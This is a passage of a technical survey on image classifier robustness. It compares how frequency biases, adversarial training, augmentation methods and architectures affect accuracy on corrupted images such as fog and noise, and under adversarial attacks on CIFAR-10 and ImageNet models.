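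The jump to 46.3% in the fourth row probably occurred because the low-frequency bias prevented a training failure, not because low frequencies themselves help against attacks. Without the bias, the network had learned to resist only the single-step attack, with 85.1% accuracy under that attack and almost none under PGD. GradAlign, a method designed to prevent this failure, did about as well as the bias, with 47.0% accuracy under PGD.

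The evidence for a trade-off between fog and noise is also weaker than it looks. Adding the low-frequency bias to single-step training lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on fog, but also by 4.9 points on clean images. When Chan and colleagues instead biased training towards high frequencies, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.2% on fog and fell from 69.4% to 62.9% on Gaussian noise, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the reported variation was about 4 points on fog and 5 to 7 on noise, so chance could account for much of these changes.

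### Low-frequency reliance without the loss on fog

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found a clearer exception. They also used the gradient's spectrum, but penalised the share of its energy outside a chosen range of frequencies. They then tested how well each network classified pictures with the high frequencies removed.

The CIFAR-10 results support the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies. When images kept only their lowest frequencies, accuracy was 18.6% with standard training, 19.5% with Gaussian noise training, 67.5% with L2 adversarial training and 78.3% with the low-frequency penalty. Noise training may therefore reduce accuracy on fog and contrast without making a network good at classifying images from low frequencies alone.

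On full-size photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, reliance on low frequencies and losses on fog came apart:

| Training | Clean | Only low frequencies left | Fog, severity 2 | Contrast, severity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 54.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 3 | 81.8% | 54.3% | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 84.4% | 67.8% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

The network with the low-frequency penalty used coarse detail best, yet it did about as well as the standard network on fog and contrast. When Krishnamachari and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight, accuracy on both rose to nearly 47%. The adversarially trained network used coarse detail no better than the standard one, but it lost 31 points on fog. Relying on low frequencies is therefore not sufficient for a large loss on fog, and on these photographs it was not necessary either.

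Another version of the penalty encouraged the network to use all frequencies evenly. It raised accuracy to 88.5% on clean images, 59.7% on fog and 53.0% on contrast. Robustness to fog therefore doesn't have to conflict with robustness to noise.

### Mixing frequencies in the training images

Researchers can also change the frequencies a network uses by altering its training images. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another and keep the first picture's label:

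hybrid = blur(x₁) + (x₂ − blur(x₂)).

The high frequencies no longer match the label, so the network learns to depend on them less. The full method also replaces the amplitudes (strengths) of the waves in the low-frequency part of x₁ with those of a third picture. It keeps the phases (positions) of x₁, which contain most of the information about shape.

The best version raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.6% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.8% to 70.1% on CIFAR-100-C. For the attack tests, Yucel and colleagues trained separate networks using both the method and single-step adversarial training. These networks reached 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.2% for adversarial training alone. The corruption and attack results come from different networks, so they don't show that one network can achieve both gains.

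The simple hybrid in the formula above, which targets only frequency, slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, to 42.1%. The full method's small gain therefore probably doesn't come from relying less on high frequencies.

On ImageNet, Yucel and colleagues varied the strength of the blur. A stronger blur moves more of the picture into the part that doesn't match the label. Strengthening the blur lowered the AlexNet-normalised error from 85 to 75 on frosted-glass blur and from 69 to 62 on defocus blur, but raised it from 58 to 63 on fog and from 63 to 68 on contrast. The predicted trade-off therefore appears even without adversarial training. The stronger blur improved the average result on ImageNet-C but worsened it on ImageNet-C̄, the set of unfamiliar corruptions, so the best balance of frequencies depends on the test.

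One way around the trade-off is to combine two networks, one specialised for robustness to high-frequency corruptions and the other for low-frequency ones. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) did this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* and improved results on ImageNet-C without lowering clean accuracy.

More recent studies also find that the best balance depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to favour simpler functions. This helped less on nine CIFAR-10-C corruptions than on other changes in the test data, perhaps because the corruptions cover a broad range of frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks where the label depends on texture. Networks trained on these tasks still relied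 heavily on low frequencies, so fog greatly reduced their accuracy while blur had little effect. Removing low frequencies from the training images improved accuracy on changed test images by up to 40%.

### Attacks can use any frequency

Adversarial attacks do not only use high frequencies. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 test set and found that its changes to the images were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies when it attacked the standard network, but concentrated at low frequencies when it attacked the adversarially trained one. The changes against the standard network are therefore high frequency only by comparison with photographs. Several failed defences, including JPEG compression, relied on the idea that removing high frequencies would stop attacks.

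Krishnamachari and colleagues explain this by the fact that PGD follows the loss gradient, so its changes to the image have much the same frequencies as the gradient. When they trained networks to be most sensitive to middle frequencies, the attacks shifted to those frequencies too. Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to high frequencies, and the attacks that still work are mostly at low frequencies.

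*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal et al., 2021) introduces an attack that limits the change at each frequency instead of at each pixel. At every step, the attack computes the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, sets the strength of every frequency to the limit ε, keeps the phases and transforms the result back into an image. It can also be restricted to a band of frequencies. Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, a limit of 8/255 was enough when the attack was unrestricted or used only high frequencies, but it needed 50/255 when it used only low frequencies.

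The group also tested RobustBench models to find the largest ε that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. By this measure, models trained only for corruption robustness did about as well as those trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks, but the measure doesn't capture how fast accuracy falls at larger ε. At ε = 20/255, all the models had almost zero accuracy. A change that uses this full limit at every frequency has an L2 norm of 20/255 × √3072, or about 4.35. That is nearly nine times the usual L2 radius, so even a good L2 defence would probably fail.

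Attacks on newer models also vary in frequency. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) finds that attacks on CLIP tend towards middle and high frequencies, where CLIP is most sensitive. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to either low or high frequencies and found both versions highly effective, at a radius of 8/255, against models that process both images and text. A model can therefore be vulnerable at frequencies that unrestricted attacks rarely use.

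### AutoAugment improves almost every corruption

Yin and colleagues concluded that more varied training images might avoid the trade-off between noise and fog, and they tested this with AutoAugment. It improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruption types:

| Corruption | Standard | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 85.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 78.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 76.2% |
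| Fog | 90.0% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 95.3% |
| Pixelate | 73.2% | 70.7% |

AutoAugment's gains on both noise and fog show that a network can improve at both ends of the frequency range, but not necessarily at every frequency. The AutoAugment network's heat map is worse than the standard network's in places. Some of the gains may also come from training images that resemble the test corruptions. In the PixMix experiments, AutoAugment slightly lowered accuracy under adversarial attack.

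## Can one model have both?

One CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-70-16 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, comes close to having both kinds of robustness. Trained against L2 attacks with extra data, it scores 95.74% on clean images and 88.23% on CIFAR-10-C. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found it 82.36% accurate under L2 attacks within a radius of 0.5. The pruned ensemble that shares the top corruption score on RobustBench, 92.78%, is only 1.0% accurate under L-infinity attacks of 8/255.

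A network that is robust to both common corruptions and adversarial perturbations is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, although some comparisons across many models seem to support that claim.

### Comparisons across many models

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, answer yes to the question in their title. They trained six ResNet-18s on ImageNet photographs sorted into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. One network had standard training, one trained on ten kinds of ordinary damage, and four trained on different L-infinity attacks. The attack size varied at random from about 1/255 to 13/255. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, the group divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones:

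| Training | PGD attack | Gaussian noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | All ten kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| All ten kinds of damage | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| PGD attacks | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Training on common corruptions left the network with no defence against PGD attacks, which is good evidence that corruption robustness does not bring adversarial robustness. The evidence that adversarial robustness does not bring corruption robustness is weaker. PGD training left the average across corruption types at 0.85, but only because large gains on noise and blur cancelled out losses on contrast, brightness and some other types.

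That balance depends on which corruptions are included. Laugros and colleagues kept one noise and one blur, because networks that resisted one noise also resisted the others, and the same was true of blurs. CIFAR-10-C has three noises and four blurs. If their noise score counted three times and their blur score four times, alongside contrast and brightness, the average would be 0.82 with standard training and 0.91 with PGD training. They report no correlation coefficients, and six networks would be too few to estimate one reliably.

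Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, kept the training fixed and varied the architecture. They tested all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers that differ in six operations inside a repeated block. Each architecture had standard training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. They ran four L-infinity attacks at radii up to 8/255 and also tested the CIFAR networks on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C.

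Their rank correlations compare attacks with other attacks, and corruptions with other corruptions. Architectures that did well on one type of corruption often did not do well on another. For the link between attacks and corruptions, the most useful result is a search for the best architecture, which they ran once for clean accuracy and once for accuracy under a single-step attack at 1/255. These are averages over 100 runs of the most successful search method:

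| Architecture chosen for | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | Adaptive PGD, 1/255 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 56.90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 93.86% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 56.57% |

Choosing an architecture for accuracy under attack raised that accuracy by 4 to 7 points and lowered corruption accuracy by 0.3 points. Three other search methods lowered corruption accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 0.8 points in all four cases, so the small losses on corruptions don't suggest a separate trade-off between corruption and adversarial robustness. Jung and colleagues did not hold clean accuracy fixed, but they found that corruption accuracy rises almost linearly with it, while accuracy under attack follows it less closely. The best architectures for clean images, attacks and corruptions differ from one another in two or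 three of the six operations.

Architecture alone gives little protection against attacks of the usual size. One network's accuracy under PGD fell from 58.2% at 0.5/255 to 0.2% at 3/255. Under multi-step attacks, the correlation between architecture rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was near zero or negative. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) trained the same 6,466 architectures adversarially and found similar rankings across datasets, so differences between architectures seem more reliable when the training itself provides some robustness.

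Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 706 models, up from 39 in an earlier analysis by Croce and colleagues. Of the 706, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 239 against L2 attacks of 0.5. Only five were trained specifically for corruptions. Li and colleagues fitted straight lines to pairs of scores and reported R², the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for.

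Among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on most types of changed image with an R² above 0.9. The fit was weaker for noise, fog and contrast, but R² on Gaussian noise was still 0.84, compared with about zero among networks with standard training. Similarly, on RobustBench, corruption accuracy rose almost point for point with clean accuracy among networks trained against the same norm.

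Accuracy under attack had "no evident correlation" with accuracy on changed images. But each regression used a single predictor, so the result can't show whether, among models with equal clean accuracy, those that resist attacks better also handle corruptions better. Li and colleagues trained many of the models themselves, and they attribute the lack of correlation partly to a large group of these with high clean accuracy and poor robustness. A collection with fewer such models might give a different result.

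A related approach, certified training, aims for a mathematical proof that no change within the radius alters the prediction. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that certified training produced large gains on some corruptions and large losses on others, with consistent results on CIFAR-10-C. Certified training usually failed on corruptions where adversarial training also did not help, and higher certified accuracy did not reliably accompany better results on corruptions.

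### Adversarial changes inside the network: RLAT

The other way to study the question is to design a method for both aims. Kireev and colleagues started from a weakness of the L2 norm, which counts a picture shifted by one pixel as very different from the original. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) distance instead compares what a neural network computes from the two pictures:

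d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²,

where φₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l and the weights αₗ come from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. On CIFAR-10-C, this distance tracks a network's error rate better than the L2 distance does, and it rises more steadily with severity.

Adversarial training with LPIPS means finding the worst picture within a distance ε of the original. That is slow, because the distance is itself a neural network and there is no simple formula for bringing a picture back within the limit. Kireev and colleagues' method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids the problem by changing the activations directly. For a single layer, it works as follows:

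1. Split the classifier into two parts, f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ computes the activations and h turns them into class scores.
2. A change δ to the picture moves the activations by u = φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The LPIPS limit requires ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε.
3. Drop the requirement that some real picture must produce u, and search for the worst u of any kind.

The inner maximum becomes

max over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε of L(h(φ(x) + u), y).

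This maximum still covers every u that a permitted image could produce, so it is at least as high as the original one. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the LPIPS adversarial loss. If u exceeds the limit, it only needs to be scaled down. With several layers, RLAT adds a separate change uₗ at each one, including the image itself, and each change has its own limit εₗ.

RLAT uses one attack step per batch. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier method of training against LPIPS attacks. Fast PAT also did worse on CIFAR-10-C, at 80.6%. The next table shows what RLAT adds to four kinds of training on a ResNet-18:

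| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean, with RLAT | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, with RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 93.1% | 74.6% | 84.1% |
| DeepAugment | 94.1% | 93.6% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 95.0% | 94.8% | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 89.6% |

RLAT's gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 1.0 as the starting method gets better. The 1.0-point gain is still useful because it comes on top of AugMix, which already varies the training images a great deal. Clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding RLAT to AugMix raised corruption accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. RLAT alone is only 0.7 points better on CIFAR-10-C than L2 adversarial training at its best radius.

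Although RLAT is a form of adversarial training, Li and colleagues measured only 0.1% accuracy when they attacked one of these ResNet-18s at the standard L-infinity radius of 8/255. They don't specify the version, but its clean accuracy of 94.7% fits the combination with AugMix and not RLAT alone. Kireev and colleagues had chosen the training limits for accuracy on corruptions, which favours small adversarial changes. They found that RLAT greatly improves robustness to LPIPS attacks, which limit changes by a different measure of size, and that it does so more than L2 training or Fast PAT.

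### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

AdvProp, described earlier, normalises clean and attacked images separately during training. Attacked images shift a network's internal features, so a single batch-normalisation layer would have to compromise between the two kinds. They share all the other weights, and training minimises

L(θ, clean layers, x, y) + L(θ, attack layers, x + δ, y).

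In their comparison of methods, Kireev and colleagues report that AdvProp gets 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, but they don't report its accuracy under attack. AdvProp's design is a reason to expect it to be low. At test time the network uses only the clean layers, and it was never trained to classify attacked images with them. An attacker would target those layers by computing the gradient through them.

Using the attack layers at test time should recover some adversarial robustness, but the network would lose the clean accuracy that the separate layers were meant to preserve. Switching between the two sets of layers would require a detector for attacked images, and an attacker could try to fool the detector as well.

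### Adversarially chosen augmentations

Another way to combine the two aims is to keep the large, visible changes of data augmentation but choose them adversarially. If T is an image transformation with adjustable settings s, training minimises

E[ max over s of L(θ, T(x; s), y) ].

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that alters images with an image-processing network, searching for the changes to the network's weights that make the images hardest to classify. The method produced the third-ranked entry on RobustBench's corruption list, with 92.17% accuracy. The paper also reports better accuracy under norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10, though RobustBench's corruption list has no figure for this. AugMax has far fewer settings to search because it looks only for the worst way to blend AugMix's operations.

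AugMax blends rotations and recolourings, which can't produce the small, arbitrary changes to individual pixels that an ordinary attack makes. An image-processing network with adjustable weights can produce a wider range of changes, but it applies the same processing across the whole picture, while a PGD attack sets each of the image's 3,072 values separately.

Jiang and Singh's RAMP starts instead with adversarial training against several norms. One part of the method penalises differences between a network's predictions under attacks in two norms, but only for images the network classifies correctly under the first attack. The other part addresses lost clean accuracy by computing an ordinary training update on clean images alongside the adversarial update, and keeping the part of the clean update that points in a similar direction to the adversarial one. RAMP does not directly target corruptions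 such as fog or blur, so any improvement on them must come from better clean accuracy or from transfer.

### A theorem about conflicting attacks

Combining attacks in several norms has limits. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that under certain assumptions no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Their examples are artificial. Each has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

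- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each an independent normal random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is on the order of 1/√d.

The L-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 2η. The L1 attacker may change the features by a total of 2. The theorem states that for every classifier,

accuracy under the L-infinity attack + accuracy under the L1 attack ≤ 1.

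Either attack is easy to resist on its own. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is 95% accurate, and the L-infinity attacker can't affect it because a change of 0.04 can't turn +1 negative. A classifier that sums the weak features is about 98% accurate. The sum averages about 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, and the L1 attacker can move it by only 2.

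The proof compares attacked examples from opposite classes. The L1 attacker uses its whole budget to reverse the strong feature, x₀, so an example labelled +1 has the strong feature of a −1 example and the weak features of a +1 example. The L-infinity attacker moves every weak feature by 2η towards the other class, which changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, so an example labelled −1 also has the strong feature of a −1 example and the weak features of a +1 example. The two attacked examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any accuracy a classifier gains on one is lost on the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, and adding the two cases gives the theorem.

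The proof works only if both attackers know the label, because each moves the features towards the wrong class. Corruptions don't depend on the label. In the same artificial data, the classifier that uses the sign of x₀ stays 95% accurate if a corruption shrinks every feature to 15% of its size, as strong contrast reduction does, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. It also stays 95% accurate if the corruption adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the noise would have to be at least ten standard deviations from its mean to reverse the sign. This classifier therefore resists both corruptions as well as the L-infinity attack.

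A different corruption could still cause a conflict. If it replaced x₀ with a coin toss, this classifier would drop to 50%, while the one that adds up the weak features would be unaffected. A conflict therefore depends on whether the corruption damages the features that survive an attack, and the theorem doesn't establish this for photographs. It also assumes attacks large enough to give a whole group of features the statistics of the other class, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 radii are meant to be too small to change what a picture shows.

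### The best joint results

For several released networks, RobustBench gives the corruption accuracy, and Li and colleagues give the accuracy under attack. They used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and whose results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

For newer networks, Li and colleagues report only a mixed score, which is the average of corruption accuracy and accuracy on four sets of new, undamaged pictures. Eight networks have both a mixed score and a known corruption accuracy, and in all eight the corruption accuracy is 8 to 10 points higher. Adding 8 to 10 points to the mixed score therefore gives a rough estimate for the others, marked "est." here:

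| Model | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 73.46% | 0.0% (L-infinity) |
| Pruned ensemble | 96.56% | 92.78% | 1.0% (L-infinity) |
| RLAT with AugMix | 94.8% | 89.6% | 0.1% (L-infinity) |
| L-infinity training, no extra data | 85.29% | 76.37% | 57.2% (L-infinity) |
| L-infinity training, extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% | 66.7% (L-infinity) |
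| L-infinity training, generated data | 93.2% | 84–86% (est.) | 70.7% (L-infinity) |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2% | 87–89% (est.) | 69.5% (L-infinity) |
| L2 training, no extra data | 90.90% | 84.90% | 74.5% (L2) |
| L2 training, extra data | 95.74% | 88.23% | 82.4% (L2) |
| L2 training, generated data | 95.54% | 88–90% (est.) | 85.0% (L2) |

The L-infinity radius is 8/255 and the L2 radius is 0.5. The networks trained with generated data come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which enlarges the training set with pictures made by a diffusion model. The highest accuracy under L-infinity attacks on RobustBench is now 73.71%, but RobustBench lists no corruption accuracy for that entry.

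Adaptive smoothing gives the strongest result against L-infinity attacks. It combines the predictions of a robust WideResNet-70-16 with those of a ResNet-152 trained for clean accuracy. By the estimate above, its accuracy on corruptions is only about four to six points lower than the pruned ensemble's. Its accuracy is 69.5% under an attack that reduces the ensemble's to 1.0%.

The L2 networks do as well or better on corruptions, but their accuracy under attack is measured on a different and usually milder test. Maini and colleagues found that an L2-trained ResNet-18 was only 27.5% accurate when the attacker could also use the L-infinity and L1 norms.

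The table can't show how much corruption accuracy a network must lose to resist attacks, because the models in it differ in size and training data. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, and the best results on both kinds of robustness also depend on extra training images. Without extra images, the adversarially trained networks score 8 points (L2) and 16 points (L-infinity) lower than the pruned ensemble on CIFAR-10-C.

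Differences in clean accuracy account for much of these gaps. Li and colleagues calculated each network's effective robustness, which is how far its mixed score lies above or below the score expected from its clean accuracy, based on the trend among adversarially trained models. The pruned ensemble was 5.4 points above the trend and the RLAT network 4.0 points above, while a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training was 1.1 points below. The two specialised models' raw scores were 19 and 16 points higher than the ResNet-18's, so about two-thirds of their lead is associated with better clean accuracy.

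### What happens when only one ingredient changes

Comparisons within a single architecture give cleaner evidence that both scores can rise together. These WideResNet-70-16s all trained against L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and differ in their additional pictures:

| Additional pictures | Clean accuracy | Mixed score | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 66.98% | 57.24% |
| Generated | 88.74% | 70.68% | 66.24% |
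| Real | 91.10% | 73.24% | 66.03% |

Generated pictures helped against attacks as much as real ones did, but real pictures helped more on clean and changed images.

Better augmentation during adversarial training has a similar but smaller effect. For a WideResNet-34-10, replacing plain random crops with IDBH, a stronger augmentation method, raised clean accuracy from 86.52% to 88.62%, accuracy under attack from 52.42% to 55.56%, and the mixed score from 68.11% to 70.96%. For a vision transformer, the same change improved all three scores by about four points. But the augmentation method has to suit the network. TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each picture, improved all three scores for the WideResNet but lowered them for the transformer.

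Training against several norms does not always help. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained this way, with each attack treated as a separate source of data and a penalty meant to make the network do equally well on all of them. It had 78.0% clean accuracy, 43.3% accuracy under attack and a mixed score of 59.9%. The ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training did better on all three measures, with 83.4%, 49.4% and 64.6%.

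*Generalist++* (2025) presents a method for reducing the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. The method scored 77.76% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the harshest level, compared with 75.20% for ordinary adversarial training. Both figures are surprisingly high, since Kireev and colleagues' adversarially trained network averaged 73.8% across all five severities. On CIFAR-100-C, ordinary adversarial training scored about 42%, and a version that trains on milder attacks scored between 45% and 48%.

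Diffusion models can also serve as a defence at test time. They add noise to a picture, then remove it along with any adversarial change. Li and colleagues exclude these defences from their comparison. They accept only networks that always give the same output for a given picture and run no optimisation during the test, because researchers have not agreed on how to attack the others properly. High scores for randomised defences have often come from attacks that did not account for the defence.

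### Attacks on corrupted images

A network that scores well on both corrupted images and adversarial attacks may still fail when the two are combined, as when someone attacks a picture taken in fog. CIFAR-10-C and the standard attacks each test only one of these problems. Li and colleagues attacked images that were already corrupted or otherwise changed. For networks trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was on average 18 points lower on these images than on the original test set. The drop was 30 points on fog and 32 on low contrast, the two corruptions that adversarial training already handles badly.

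Some networks did much worse than average. One adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 60.9% accuracy under attack on clean images, but this fell by 46 points when the images had Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9 points. Three other networks trained with the same method did not have this problem, so the method is probably not the cause. Networks that combined adversarial training with AutoAugment or IDBH consistently failed in a similar way. IDBH had improved the average scores of both architectures above, so a network can do better on the separate tests and still be weak to attacks on noisy images.

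*AROID* (2023) learns a suitable augmentation for each image during adversarial training. The paper also ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-C images, and AROID had the highest accuracy of the augmentation methods compared, both with and without the attack.
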